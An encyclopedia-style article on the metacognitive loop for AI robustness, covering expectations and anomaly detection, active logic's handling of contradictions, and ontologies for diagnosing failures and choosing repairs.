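# The metacognitive loop and perturbation tolerance in AI systems

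## What the metacognitive loop is and what problem it addresses

The metacognitive loop is a method in artificial intelligence (AI) for helping a program recover from problems its designers did not foresee. A separate component monitors the program's performance, compares it with explicit expectations, and intervenes when the two differ. Michael Anderson, Don Perlis, Tim Oates and colleagues at universities in Maryland developed the method from the early 2000s. The name combines "metacognition", psychologists' word for thinking about one's own thinking, with the loop of three steps the component repeats: note that something is wrong, assess what kind of problem it is, and guide a response into place.

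### Brittleness and perturbation tolerance

The metacognitive loop addresses brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail badly when conditions depart even slightly from those its designers anticipated. Cox and Perlis (2011), in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which nobody would expect to play even mediocre checkers because its engineers built it for chess. This matters little in a chess machine but is a serious fault in a robot or spacecraft that has to work unattended while its surroundings change. The usual remedy is for programmers to list the situations in which the system could fail and write a reaction for each. Cox and Perlis regard this as intractable because the list would have to cover every possible failure.

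Most of the vocabulary comes from *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005). It defines a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects the system's performance. Performance means any measurable aspect of how the system operates, such as its reasoning speed, the validity of its inferences, the number of tasks it completes, or its average reward. A perturbation can be a new obstacle on a road, a drift in a camera's calibration, or the growth of a knowledge base until it is too large to search quickly. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to return quickly to the expected level of performance after a perturbation. A system can therefore be tolerant even if its performance drops sharply, as long as it recovers quickly.

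Perturbation tolerance generalises "elaboration tolerance", a term that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used in 1998 for how easily a reasoning agent can add axioms to its knowledge base or delete them. A delivery planner that works from logical statements has high elaboration tolerance if it can add "the bridge is closed" without rewriting everything else. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) point out in *The metacognitive loop I* that McCarthy's notion applies only to formal, symbolic systems, and that an elaboration is an action someone takes to change such a system. A robot's problem may be a worn wheel or a badly trained steering routine, where there is no axiom to add. Perturbation tolerance also covers these cases, and the repair may be to recalibrate a sensor or retrain a component.

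To detect that its performance has dropped, a program needs an expectation to compare it with. An expectation is an explicit statement of what should happen, or of how well the system should be doing, that the program can check against observation. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) gives a simple example in which the action "go to location X" carries the expectation "be at location X within ten seconds". An anomaly is a mismatch between an expectation and what the system observes. It serves as evidence of a perturbation, which is the change itself and may be invisible to the system. Because the loop detects changes only through anomalies, it can miss a change that matters, or raise a false alarm when nothing that matters to performance has changed.

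The host is the system being observed, and the monitor is the component that runs the loop over it. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues (2010), in *The Metacognitive Loop*, call the monitor a "generalized metacognition module" and intend it to work with a planner, a mobile robot or a dialogue program. The host supplies its expectations, its sensor readings and a list of the corrections it can carry out. The monitor sends back a correction to try.

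### A robot at a fence

The group's favourite example is a vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, the US defence research agency's race for driverless vehicles. The vehicle ran into a fence that its sensors could not detect, so its control program kept driving forward. Haidarian and colleagues describe a chain-link fence and wheels spinning uselessly, and Anderson and colleagues add that someone eventually had to shut the vehicle down before it burned out its motors.

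That vehicle had no metacognitive loop. If it had had one, the command to drive forward would have come with an expectation that the vehicle's position would change. When the wheels turned and the position stayed the same, the monitor would have detected an anomaly. This would not have required a better fence detector, because the comparison involves only the command and the lack of movement, not the sensors that missed the fence.

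Next the monitor assesses the anomaly. An obstacle the sensors cannot detect, wheels slipping in mud, or a failed position sensor could have caused it. In the 2005 design, the monitor looks for the anomaly in a stored list of anomaly types, and a match leads to a list of possible responses. Later versions replace these lists with three ontologies (linked hierarchies of concepts) for indications, failures and responses. In either design, the monitor can proceed without being certain of the cause.

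The monitor then guides a response into place. Haidarian and colleagues suggest small random movements, which might free the vehicle. The monitor keeps checking whether the vehicle is making progress. If it is, the monitor treats the anomaly as resolved and the host carries on. If not, the monitor treats the failed response as a further anomaly and returns to its remaining options, with stopping the motors and calling for help as the last resort. Anderson and Perlis add a safeguard in case the monitor gets stuck in its own repairs. When enough time passes without progress on a goal, the delay counts as an anomaly and forces a decision to abandon the goal, postpone it or ask for help.

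Stopping the motors would have spared them, though it would not have got the vehicle past the fence. The group often makes the point that a system can do better just by detecting that something is wrong, even when it cannot work out what.

Their other stock example is a NASA satellite. Its controllers commanded it to turn and look at an object away from Earth but left out the command to turn back. Its antenna then pointed the wrong way, so no further command could reach it. An expectation of frequent contact with Earth would have exposed the problem, and the satellite's builders could have written that expectation without foreseeing this particular mistake. The 2005 essay and the 2006 paper both describe the satellite as lost, but the 2006 paper adds that mission control waited months for the orbit to bring it into a position to receive commands, which sounds more like a long interruption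 than a permanent loss. Neither account names the satellite or cites a source, so the story is best taken as an illustration.

### In what sense the loop is metacognitive

Metacognition is cognition about cognition, and psychologists commonly divide it into monitoring and control. In Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens's model of human metacognition, ordinary mental processes such as perceiving and planning form an object level, with a meta-level above it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. A student is monitoring when she realises halfway through a page that she has taken nothing in, and exercising control when she decides to reread it.

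Anderson and Oates (2007), in *A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning*, apply the same pattern to machines. A component X monitors and controls a component Y if X receives information about Y's state and sends control information to Y. X and Y may be the same component. The relationship is metacognitive when Y is a cognitive component. In the metacognitive loop, X is the monitor and Y is the host.

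Whether Y is cognitive depends on the host, and in some of the group's own applications it was not. Cox and colleagues concede in a footnote that the versions for robot navigation and for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) were not metacognitive in the strict sense. Those systems had no explicit store of knowledge, and the monitor acted directly on behaviour rather than on beliefs. The robot at the fence looks like a borderline case for the same reason, since its monitor checks and corrects movement.

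A thought experiment in the 2005 essay comes closer to the strict sense. A robot geologist has classified more than 90 per cent of rock samples correctly at a desert test site on Earth, but on Mars it labels nearly everything "unknown". The monitor treats this as an anomaly and has the robot analyse rocks of known type. Every result is correct, so the analysis routines are sound and the fault may lie in the categories. The robot then finds that its unknown samples fall into four natural groups, and it sends the data to Earth for advice. The robot is monitoring its own set of concepts, which it has to represent as something that could be wrong. Anderson and Perlis acknowledged that such a robot was beyond the state of the art at the time.

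They also cite some evidence from humans. Students judge how difficult material is and choose their study strategies accordingly, and the accuracy of these judgements correlates with academic performance. Patients with damage to the frontal lobe, which appears to have a special role in metacognition, have trouble adjusting when a word they have learned to apply to big things turns out to mean small things. These findings support the idea that people rely on self-monitoring when something unfamiliar happens. They give much weaker support to the further idea that people rely on a small set of general strategies, because neither finding bears on how many strategies there are.

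### From active logic to a larger architecture

The research programme grew out of work on logic. The University of Maryland's *Publications of Don Perlis* lists a technical report on "reasoning situated in time" from 1988, a journal version from 1990, and papers on active logic through the following decade. In active logic, each inference takes a time step, so a reasoner can refer to its own past reasoning. It can record that it held two contradictory beliefs a moment ago and start a repair, whereas a classical reasoner could derive anything from the contradiction. In the later 1990s, Perlis and his colleagues applied this to conversation between people and computers, where misunderstandings are common and the speakers can often fix them by talking about them.

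The 2005 essay turned these methods into a general approach. If a system records what it expects, its logic can handle a failed expectation like any other contradiction, whether the failure occurs in a conversation or in a robot's wheels. Experiments in 2006 tested the loop on reinforcement learners whose rewards suddenly changed. The monitor was closely suited to these learners, tracking such things as the size of rewards and the time between them.

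Between about 2008 and 2011 the group worked on a monitor that would not need such tailoring. The three ontologies date from this period. They describe anomalies, failures and responses in terms abstract enough to apply to many hosts. By 2011 some of the same researchers (Cox and colleagues) had also observed that the loop had only a weak model of perception and no model of memory. It also had no explicit model of itself, so it could not answer questions such as which tasks it was good at. They argued for a new architecture that included metacognition from the start, rather than adding the missing parts one at a time.

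The result was MIDCA, the Metacognitive, Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture. One of its two cycles deals with the world and the other with the agent's own reasoning, and Cox and Perlis describe a plan to apply the loop's principles in both. Cox and Oates, in *MIDCA*, report on the year to May 2013, when the team was assembling a first version from existing programs, including the planner SHOP2 and Cox's story-understanding program Meta-AQUA, which learned from its own failures to explain events. A 2016 conference paper, also titled *MIDCA*, presents version 1.3, which generates new goals when something surprising happens. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, describes renewed attention to self-monitoring in AI following the field's recent advances.

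### The central claim

In their 2006 paper, Anderson and colleagues claim that noting, assessing and responding to anomalies is a better route to perturbation tolerance than any of three alternatives. The first is to ignore the problem, which they think needs no rebuttal. The second is to build in every solution at the design stage, and they cite the fence and the satellite as evidence against it. The third is to continually monitor and model a sizeable part of the world. They object that the world is vast and nobody can know in advance which parts will matter, whereas a system is relatively small and its performance variables are known. Changes in the world that affect performance will show up as anomalies, and the system can safely ignore the rest. When an anomaly does require a closer look at the world, the search is at least limited.

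The claim has a further part, on which the hope for a general-purpose monitor depends. The group holds that a small number of strategies will do for the great majority of problems. Haidarian and colleagues list examples:

- give up on the task, ignore the anomaly, or shut down
- try again, or make small random changes
- confirm the data, or check the equipment
- ask for help, or start training

They say that people "muddle through" unfamiliar situations with strategies of this sort, and that a program could do the same. They contrast this with fault detection, isolation and recovery, an engineering approach that has similar phases but depends on a detailed model of the particular system and on quite specific fixes.

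Haidarian and colleagues themselves raise the objection that general expectations and responses may only change the form of the problem, since someone still has to supply them. The host's designer provides the initial expectations, although the system can adjust these or learn new ones as it runs. Their answer is that the general strategies are few and that programmers can specify them as algorithms. If they are right, the designer has less to specify. For example, the single expectation that a satellite should hear from Earth regularly covers a forgotten command, a jammed antenna and a dead receiver. Listing the ways a satellite can lose contact would take far longer, and the list might still be incomplete.

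*Improving Robustness with Generalized Meta-Cognition*, a University of Maryland project summary, makes the most ambitious claim. It says that the loop can potentially be added to any error-prone system to improve robustness "across the board" and save engineers time writing error-handling code. The research papers are more cautious. Haidarian and colleagues write that the monitor is no "magic-bullet intelligence" that finds the perfect action for every situation, and that it may well conclude that it can't resolve a difficulty and ask for help or give up. Anderson and colleagues say that the loop will not help in every case. It can miss a perturbation, report one that never happened, or intervene when doing nothing would have been better.

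## Setting expectations and noticing when they fail

A monitor can only catch failures that violate some expectation. If the system has no expectation that turning the wheels will move the vehicle, it won't detect an anomaly when they spin in place. If an expectation is too strict, the monitor reports anomalies when nothing is wrong. The first stage of the loop is therefore largely a design task, in which someone decides what the system should expect and how large a mismatch should count as an anomaly.

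### Where expectations come from

The designer can write some expectations in advance, from general knowledge of the machine's purpose. A satellite, for example, should have frequent contact with Earth. Anderson and Perlis give another example in their plan for a search-and-rescue robot that would enter a damaged building, find the people inside and bring them food and water. The robot should be making progress through the building, whatever the building looks like. Writing such expectations may also help before the system runs, because a designer who has to specify what the system should expect in each state is likely to find some mistakes.

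Other expectations come from models of what actions do. A planner already uses such a model to choose actions by their predicted effects, so it can attach an expectation to each action with little extra work. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues recommended doing this for every action, both within individual components and for the system as a whole. The rescue robot could combine these predictions with its sensor readings and its map. If the sonar shows a clear path, the robot should move when it drives forward, and if the map shows a passageway, there should be one when the robot gets there.

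A system can also form expectations from experience. The designer of a reinforcement learner often can't say in advance how much reward it should collect, but the learner can record what it has collected so far and expect that to continue. In the group's experiments, learners recorded their average reward per turn, the average time between rewards, and the reward they received in each state. This makes less work for the designer, but a learner that performs badly while forming its expectations will expect to perform badly, and its monitor won't detect a problem. The rewards in those experiments were fixed amounts. If rewards varied by chance, the expectation would have to describe a range or distribution, which Anderson and colleagues thought possible in principle.

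### What an expectation can be about

An expectation fails when the system expects A but observes not-A, whatever the source of the expectation. The source affects how soon the expectation can fail and how much the system can learn from the failure.

An expectation about the outcome of an action can fail as soon as the action ends, and the failure shows which action was involved. Deadlines are useful for detecting that something hasn't happened. A dialogue program that has asked a question may expect a reply within a set time. Without that limit, a silent user gives it no event to react to. An expectation about average performance can catch a gradual decline in which no single action visibly fails, but it gives little indication of the cause, and the average takes time to change.

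Designers may not know in advance which measure will be useful. In the reinforcement-learning work, Anderson and Perlis found that average reward per turn was not particularly useful, while the time between rewards was an extremely important indicator. This may be because the average includes turns from before the change, while the wait for the next reward starts to grow unusually long as soon as the learner gets stuck.

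Anderson and colleagues use the term "barrier perturbation" for a problem that blocks further progress on a task, such as a missing fact without which a line of reasoning cannot continue. The monitor doesn't have to decide whether the mismatch is large enough to act on, because the system can't reach its goal until something changes.

Monitoring matters most for systems that have stopped learning. A reinforcement learner that keeps exploring will eventually adapt to a change even without a monitor. But designers often switch learning off, because random exploratory actions can be disastrous in some settings and continued training can make a system drift. For example, a pattern recogniser that sees a long run of borderline cases may gradually change its categories in ways nobody wanted. Once learning is off, a perturbation will keep harming the system's performance until something detects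 it and intervenes.

### Monitoring oneself or monitoring the world

Anderson and colleagues favour setting expectations for a system's own performance over monitoring its surroundings in detail, because the world is too large to model, while the system is small and its performance measures are known. They compare this approach with several alternatives from reinforcement learning. In one, published by Wiering in 2001, the learner tracks the state of every object that can change and learns a new policy when one does. This works if the designer knows which objects can change, but it is hard to extend to a poorly known environment. Another alternative builds the probability of future changes into the learner's decisions from the start. This requires knowing in advance what might change, and it makes the policy somewhat worse for current conditions because the learner is also allowing for changes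 that may never happen. A self-monitoring learner can use the best policy for current conditions until its performance falls.

The contrast between self-monitoring and monitoring the world is less sharp than it sounds. Checking whether a vehicle has moved requires a position sensor, so self-monitoring still depends on observing the world, though much less of it. Knowing a system's performance measures is also different from knowing which ones to watch, as the disappointing results for average reward show.

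Self-monitoring also detects a change only after it has affected performance. A vehicle pushing against a fence loses only a little time to this delay, but a vehicle approaching a cliff would get no warning before it fell. For hazards like that, a designer still has to provide sensors that detect the hazard directly.

Anderson and colleagues concede that the monitor also misses changes that create an opportunity without making anything worse. Suppose a learner moving around a grid has learned to avoid a square that carries a penalty. If the penalty turns into a large reward, the learner keeps receiving the same rewards as before. No expectation fails, so the monitor detects nothing, and the learner goes on avoiding what is now the best square on the grid.

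The learner could still find the reward by accident, but this is unlikely. It takes a random action with probability ε, its exploration rate. If ε is 0.05 and there are four possible moves, as in the group's own grid, a learner next to the reward square would step onto it with a probability of 0.05 × ¼, or 1 in 80. It would also seldom be next to that square, because its policy leads it elsewhere.

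Anderson and colleagues reply that imperfect knowledge is a problem for every approach, which is true, since a system that monitored the world would also have to monitor the right part of it. But the gap is connected to the advantage they claim, because a system that stops exploring and relies on its monitor to detect trouble will do better while conditions hold but will be less likely to discover that they have improved. Its expectations are based on its past performance, which may be well below what it could now achieve.

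### How sensitive the detector should be

When a measure varies, someone has to decide how far it may stray before the monitor reports an anomaly. A tight threshold catches real changes sooner but also reacts to more chance fluctuations. Loosening it reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses small problems and responds later to large ones. The same threshold produces more false alarms in a noisy environment.

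With a more sensitive detector, the group's learners reacted faster to large changes in the rewards but also overreacted to minor dips. Some discarded and relearned their whole policy three or four times in a single run. After very small changes, it was often better to do little or nothing.

A monitor can reduce false alarms without loosening its threshold by waiting for repeated violations. Suppose that a healthy system fails a check by chance 5 per cent of the time, and that the checks are independent. A monitor that responds to every violation will raise a false alarm about once in 20 checks. If it waits for three violations in a row, it will raise one about once in 8,400. The violations have to be consecutive, or at least close together, because a monitor that responds to every third violation, however far apart they are, will raise a false alarm about once in 60 checks.

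In practice the checks are rarely independent. A single brief disturbance can cause several violations in quick succession and use up the whole allowance. So in their most elaborate version, Anderson and colleagues had the monitor briefly ignore some kinds of repeated anomaly. The monitor also paused after each repair to give it time to work, but it could not respond to a second, genuine change during the pause.

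Waiting for repeated violations also delays the response to a real problem, and the delay can be long even when the monitor requires only three. The simplest monitor in the 2006 experiments discarded the policy when an expected reward failed to arrive three times in a row. But when the reward in a square turned into a penalty, the learner would visit that square about twice and then learn to avoid it, so the third violation came only by chance, perhaps much later.

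The right threshold also depends on what the system will do when the monitor reports an anomaly. A false alarm wastes only a few seconds if the system responds by repeating a question to a user, but if it responds by discarding everything it has learned, it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence. Anderson and Perlis suggest that the system could also reset the time limit on how long it tolerates a lack of progress, depending on how important the goal is.

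### Noticing trouble in reasoning

When a system reasons with explicit statements, a violated expectation can appear as a contradiction in its knowledge base (its store of current beliefs). For example, an expectation may add A, and an observation may then add not-A. Anderson and Perlis report that they could express a very wide range of anomalies this way, including conflicting reports from two trusted sources. The monitor then needs only a general ability to detect contradictory pairs.

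Classical logic is badly suited to this because a contradiction in it entails every other statement. Suppose a reasoner believes both P and not-P. From P it can infer "P or Q", where Q is any statement, because an "or" statement is true if either half is. Not-P then rules out the first half, leaving Q. A reasoner that believed its guest both had and had not arrived could therefore prove that the restaurant was on fire. Logicians call a logic with this property "explosive" and one without it "paraconsistent". Anderson and colleagues call the practical consequence of explosiveness the swamping problem.

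A reasoner cannot always keep its knowledge base free of contradictions by checking each new statement before accepting it. To accept P safely, it would have to establish that ¬P does not follow from what it already believes. In a language as expressive as first-order logic, which can make general statements about all objects of a kind, consistency is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can perform this check in every case. A search for a proof of ¬P may run forever without finding one or showing that none exists. In simpler languages the check always finishes, but it may take too long. A truth table for statements built from 30 basic propositions has more than a billion rows.

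Overwriting whatever beliefs the sensors contradict does not solve the problem either, because sensors can be wrong. Even a correct reading may conflict with a belief only indirectly, through several other beliefs, which makes it unclear which one to overwrite.

### The rules of active logic

Active logic avoids both explosion and the full consistency check by treating reasoning as a process that takes time. It belongs to a family called step logics, which Elgot-Drapkin developed in a 1988 dissertation at the University of Maryland. At each moment, a reasoner in active logic has only the conclusions it has drawn so far, whereas a classical logic defines the complete set of conclusions that follow from some premises. The university's introduction to the method, *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, suggests thinking of a step as about a tenth of a second.

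Four rules do most of the work:

| Rule | At step i | At step i+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Now(i) | Now(i+1) |
| Modus ponens | A, A → B | B |
| Inheritance | A, provided that ¬A is absent and A is not Now(i) | A |
| Contradiction | P, ¬P | Contra(i, P, ¬P) |

The clock rule replaces the belief that it is step i with the belief that it is step i+1. The current time is a belief like any other, so the reasoner can use it in inferences. For example, it can conclude that a plan it is still working out would now take longer than the time left before a deadline.

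Modus ponens is the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". The time-stepped version adds B to the knowledge base one step later. Until the reasoner applies the rule, it does not believe B, even though B follows from what it believes.

Inheritance carries beliefs forward from one step to the next, except for the belief about the current time and any belief whose negation is also present. If the time were inherited, outdated clock readings would accumulate.

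Under the contradiction rule, if P and ¬P were both in the knowledge base at step i, the reasoner records Contra(i, P, ¬P) at step i+1. This statement is about the reasoner's own beliefs and leaves open whether P is true. The inheritance rule drops both P and ¬P, so neither serves as a premise any longer. The reasoner can then investigate the conflict or do without the two beliefs for the time being.

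### A late lunch guest

Anderson and Perlis illustrate the rules with a person, B, who is waiting in a restaurant and expects to see A at noon. The knowledge base contains Expect(See(A), 12:00), together with a general rule that turns expectations into assertions when their time comes:

(Expect(x, t) ∧ Now(t)) → Assert(x)

If the reasoner expects x at time t, it should assert x when t arrives. Each step in the example takes a minute to keep it readable, and A is late.

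| Time | What is new | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | ¬See(A) | B is looking for A and doesn't see him |
| 12:00 | Now(12:00) | the clock rule |
| 12:01 | Assert(See(A)) | modus ponens, from the expectation and the time |
| 12:02 | See(A) | the reasoner carries out the assertion |
| 12:03 | Contra(12:02, See(A), ¬See(A)) | the contradiction rule |

At 12:02 the knowledge base contains both See(A) and ¬See(A). A classical reasoner could derive any statement from this contradiction. Here, the only new conclusion at 12:03 is that a contradiction existed at 12:02, and neither of the conflicting beliefs remains in the knowledge base. B now has an explicit record of the anomaly and might respond by phoning A.

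For the example to work, B's perception has to supply ¬See(A) explicitly. Nobody would want a vision system to list everything it fails to see, so Anderson and Perlis suggest that it assert such negative facts only about things it is actively looking for. The clock prevents duplicate alarms. The expectation is still in the knowledge base at 12:03, but the rule needs Now(12:00) to fire, and that belief lasted for only one step.

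The anomaly appears three steps after noon. This delay would be negligible at a tenth of a second per step, but it is built in, and it grows with the number of inferences needed to make the two conflicting statements explicit.

### What a direct check misses

The contradiction rule only recognises a statement paired with its exact negation, but beliefs can be inconsistent without containing such a pair. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of Fred, who believes that John is from the Midwest, that John is unhappy if he is from the Midwest, and that John is happy. These beliefs cannot all be true, but no two of them directly contradict each other.

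If Fred applies modus ponens, he will conclude one step later that John is unhappy. The contradiction rule can then flag the conflict at the next step. If Fred never puts the two premises together, he won't notice the conflict and may act on the belief that John is happy.

The group's defence is that any reasoner can only work with what it has inferred so far, and that an indirect contradiction that causes trouble may sooner or later produce a direct one. Nothing in the rules guarantees this. A contradiction will surface if the reasoner happens to draw the necessary inferences, which depends on where it directs its attention. A conflict that takes ten inferences to expose could do a good deal of harm before the reasoner notices it.

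Anderson and colleagues also accept that their shortcut makes inconsistency more likely. Before adding P, an active-logic reasoner looks only for ¬P itself in the knowledge base, so it can add statements that a full check would have rejected. The search takes time proportional to the size of the knowledge base, which is manageable, though it has led them to move old beliefs to a log file. They think the trade-off is worthwhile because they regard contradictions as inevitable in practice and full checks as impractical.

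The rules also add work to the repair. Suppose the reasoner used P to derive R before it discovered that it also believed ¬P. The contradiction rule sets P aside, but R stays because the inheritance rule removes a belief only when its own negation is present. To repair the contradiction, the reasoner must therefore trace which conclusions came from which premises. Active logic keeps a history that makes this possible.

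### A formal account of what follows from what

For many years the group used active logic without a formal semantics, which is a mathematical account of what its statements mean and which inferences are legitimate. Such an account was difficult to give because the standard approach counts an inference as valid if its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. Inconsistent premises are not true in any situation, so every conclusion counts as valid, which brings back the problem of explosion.

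Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues made a first, restricted attempt at a semantics in *On the reasoning of real-world agents*. The 2008 paper gives a fuller version, based on the idea that inconsistent beliefs seem consistent to a reasoner who has not noticed the conflict. The paper represents this with an apperception function, which attaches a numerical label to each occurrence of a basic proposition. Occurrences with different labels count as different propositions. If a reasoner believes both P and ¬P, the function can relabel them as P¹ and ¬P², which no longer conflict, as if the reasoner had not realised that the two beliefs concern the same thing.

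Some relabelling always makes the beliefs consistent, because every occurrence can have its own label. After any direct contradictions have dropped out, a statement about the world follows in one step if it follows classically from the beliefs under some consistent relabelling. The paper proves that this definition agrees with classical logic when the original beliefs are consistent and not relabelled. It also proves that an arbitrary statement no longer follows from a contradiction.

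In the group's earlier attempt at the definition, all the labels returned to zero after each step, and Johan Hovold showed that this still allowed explosion. For example, the beliefs P, P → Q and ¬Q are jointly inconsistent. At the first step, the reasoner can relabel P where it stands alone, so that it no longer connects with P → Q. The set is now consistent, and ¬Q classically implies Q → R for any R, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The labels then reset. At the second step, the reasoner can relabel ¬Q instead, and go from P to Q and from Q to R. Since R was arbitrary, it can prove anything in two steps.

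The 2008 version keeps the labels from one step to the next, which blocks Hovold's proof. But every relabelling breaks connections between beliefs, so a reasoner that followed the definition literally might soon be able to infer little more. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a working system could go back to resetting the labels, provided it lacked the rule for inferring Q → R from ¬Q. A system with just the four rules above, plus one for recording what it believed a step ago, would meet this condition. They admit that what it could infer would be somewhat limited, and they leave open which larger sets of rules would be safe.

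These results show that a reasoner can tolerate contradictions in a principled way, but they cover only a single agent in an unchanging world, using an essentially propositional language. The group wanted to handle robots and conversations in changing worlds, and as of 2008 it had yet to extend the proofs to these cases.

### Changing one's mind in real time

Goldberg and Perlis discuss what happens after the contradiction rule fires in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*. Their system, ALMA 2.0, can put a belief in quotation marks and then make statements about it, for instance that it distrusts the belief or that another agent holds it. A formula cannot normally be the subject of another formula, so the quotation marks turn the belief into an object the system can refer to.

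One test case concerns a cephalopod named Steve. The system starts with the rules that mollusks have shells, that cephalopods are mollusks, and that cephalopods have no shells. It then observes that Steve is a cephalopod. One step later it infers that he has no shell and that he is a mollusk. After another step it infers from the rule about mollusks that he has a shell. The contradiction rule then sets aside both conclusions about the shell.

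The system then uses its record of where each conclusion came from. The claim that Steve has no shell rests on the narrower category, so the system treats Steve as a counterexample to the broader rule. It rewrites "mollusks have shells" as a default that applies to any mollusk the knowledge base doesn't list as abnormal in this respect. Finally, it reinstates the belief that Steve has no shell.

The system takes several steps to resolve the contradiction. Goldberg and Perlis had it answer "does Steve have a shell?" at every step. At step 5, after deriving both conclusions again, it answered both yes and no. It detected this second contradiction at step 6 and had settled on no by step 8. A program that had to act on its beliefs at step 5 would have had no sound basis for its action.

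The default rule uses the same shortcut as the check for contradictions. Many theories of default reasoning let a reasoner assume that a bird flies if the reasoner cannot infer "it does not fly" from what it knows. That requires a consistency test, which has the difficulties already described. Goldberg and Perlis check only whether "it does not fly" is in the knowledge base at that moment. This check is quick, but its result can change at the next step.

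Another test shows how this can produce a false alarm. An agent called Alma tells Bob that she has decided to give Carol a cake, while Carol is close enough to overhear. Alma has a default rule that people not known to be nearby have not heard a remark. She takes a few steps to retrieve the fact of Carol's position, so she first concludes that Carol did not hear, and one step later that Carol did. The contradiction rule detects the conflict, and Alma resolves it correctly. The anomaly came entirely from the order in which she drew her conclusions, since nothing in the world had changed and none of her information was wrong.

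Goldberg and Perlis argue that such reversals are appropriate, since a reasoner that learns more ought to change its mind. They add that it might sometimes do better to withhold judgement when it has reason to expect a fuller answer soon, but they do not specify when. A reasoner that waits responds more slowly but raises fewer false alarms, as does a learner that waits for a third missed reward.

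## Diagnosing a failure and choosing a repair

A violated expectation signals a problem but seldom identifies its cause. If a learner enters a square where it expects a reward and receives nothing, someone may have moved the reward, the reward sensor may have broken, or the reward may have failed to appear just this once. Each cause calls for a different response. In the group's early systems, programmers wrote diagnosis and repair rules for one particular host. The general-purpose monitor instead uses three ontologies, which its developers hoped to reuse across hosts.

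### Three linked ontologies

The ontologies cover indications, failures and responses. An indication is a sign of trouble, such as a reward that did not arrive. A failure is an underlying cause, such as a broken sensor or an out-of-date model. A response is something the system can do about it, such as recalibrating the sensor or learning again. The monitor uses the indications to note an anomaly, the failures to assess it and the responses to guide the repair.

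The core of this structure is a set of abstract concepts that should apply to any host. Host-specific nodes sit at the two outer edges. On the input side, the host's expectations connect to the general indications. On the output side, the general responses lead to corrections that the host can carry out. Anderson, Schmill and colleagues explain in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* (2007) that the failure ontology, which lies between the indications and the responses, has no host-specific nodes. The monitor's reasoning therefore starts with a concrete event, becomes more abstract as it looks for a cause, and becomes concrete again when it recommends an action.

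The host's designer must still list expectations and corrections, give each correction a cost, and declare general facts about the host, such as that it uses reinforcement learning. The monitor's developers must supply the core and its links. Perlis and Cox (2012) report in *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* that, for dialogue systems, the team reviewed research on conversation and ran experiments in which people talked to chatbots. The team then built a set of ontologies from the results, as part of an effort to find out how much structure different hosts share.

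### Why symptoms do not lead straight to repairs

Earlier versions of the loop went directly from a violated expectation to a response. The group added the failure ontology because the same symptom can have several causes. A missing reward may point to a broken sensor or an outdated model, which need different repairs.

A single failure can also cause several symptoms. A faulty position sensor can make a moving vehicle appear to stand still and arrive late, and can produce readings that conflict with its map. A monitor that matched each symptom to a separate repair might try to free the wheels, replan the route and redraw the map. With a failure layer, all three symptoms support the same diagnosis. Some failures also become plausible only when several indications occur together, which a list of separate symptoms cannot express.

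Diagnosing the cause of a failure also helps when a repair doesn't work. If two repairs address the same cause, the failure of one is a reason to doubt the diagnosis, and therefore the other repair. A monitor that chose repairs directly from symptoms could rule out only the repair that failed.

### A missing reward

Schmill, Oates and colleagues follow a diagnosis through all three ontologies in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008). The host is a reinforcement learner on a grid. It uses Q-learning, so it keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action in each square will eventually bring. The learner is about to step into a square that has always contained a reward. It expects its horizontal position to fall by one, its vertical position to stay the same, and a reward of a certain size to arrive. But someone has moved the reward, so both position readings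 match the expectations and no reward arrives.

The monitor makes a fresh copy of the ontologies for this anomaly and enters the details of the violation. The expectation concerned a reward, and a reading that should have changed did not. This raises belief in two general indications, "reward" and "unchanged", which together raise belief in the event "reward not received". The rest of the diagnosis does not depend on the host being on a grid.

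Diagnostic links lead from "reward not received" to two failures, "sensor failure" and "model error", each with more specific versions below it. A failing sensor may report nothing or report false data. A model error may affect a predictive model, which forecasts what will happen, or a procedural model, which determines how the system performs a task. Schmill and colleagues single out a failure of the predictive model here. The learner's Q-values are predictions, and a missing reward often means they no longer fit the world.

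Prescriptive links lead from the model errors to the general responses "modify predictive models" and "modify procedural models". Below these are three corrections that this host can carry out:

- raise the learning rate, written α, so that each new result changes the Q-values by more
- raise the exploration rate, ε, so that the learner takes more random actions
- reset the Q-values and learn from scratch

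The monitor considers resetting the Q-values only because the designer has declared that the host uses reinforcement learning. The declaration gives this response a prior probability above zero.

The diagnosis does not determine which correction is best. A higher learning rate makes the learner abandon the old square sooner but does not direct it towards the new one. A higher exploration rate makes the learner more likely to find the reward's new location, but it will waste moves for as long as the rate stays high. A reset removes the outdated estimates along with everything the learner knew that was still correct.

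Schmill and colleagues concede that a programmer could easily have anticipated every choice in this example and written it into the learner. Such a simple host can fail in only a few ways and respond in perhaps even fewer. They expected the ontologies to be more useful in systems with several interacting components, and had begun building such a system as a testbed.

### One diagnosis for different hosts

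Schmill, Josyula and colleagues (2007) describe two very different hosts in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*. One controls a tank in a video game and expects the tank to survive, but an enemy gun emplacement destroys it. The other is a dialogue program that expects its record of the user's intentions to be free of contradictions, but the user says "no", which contradicts an intention already on record.

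In both cases the monitor reaches the same indication, "unanticipated state change", and then the same two possible causes, a predictive or a procedural model error. But the game player responds by building a model of the gun emplacement and then a better plan, while the dialogue program revises its account of what the user wants.

These walk-throughs illustrate how the reasoning should proceed but do not measure how well it works. They also agree partly because the categories are broad. Almost any surprise involves a state that changed when it should not have, or stayed the same when it should have changed, and an incorrect model can explain most surprises. After such a broad diagnosis, the host still needs a planner or learning routine that can find the actual error.

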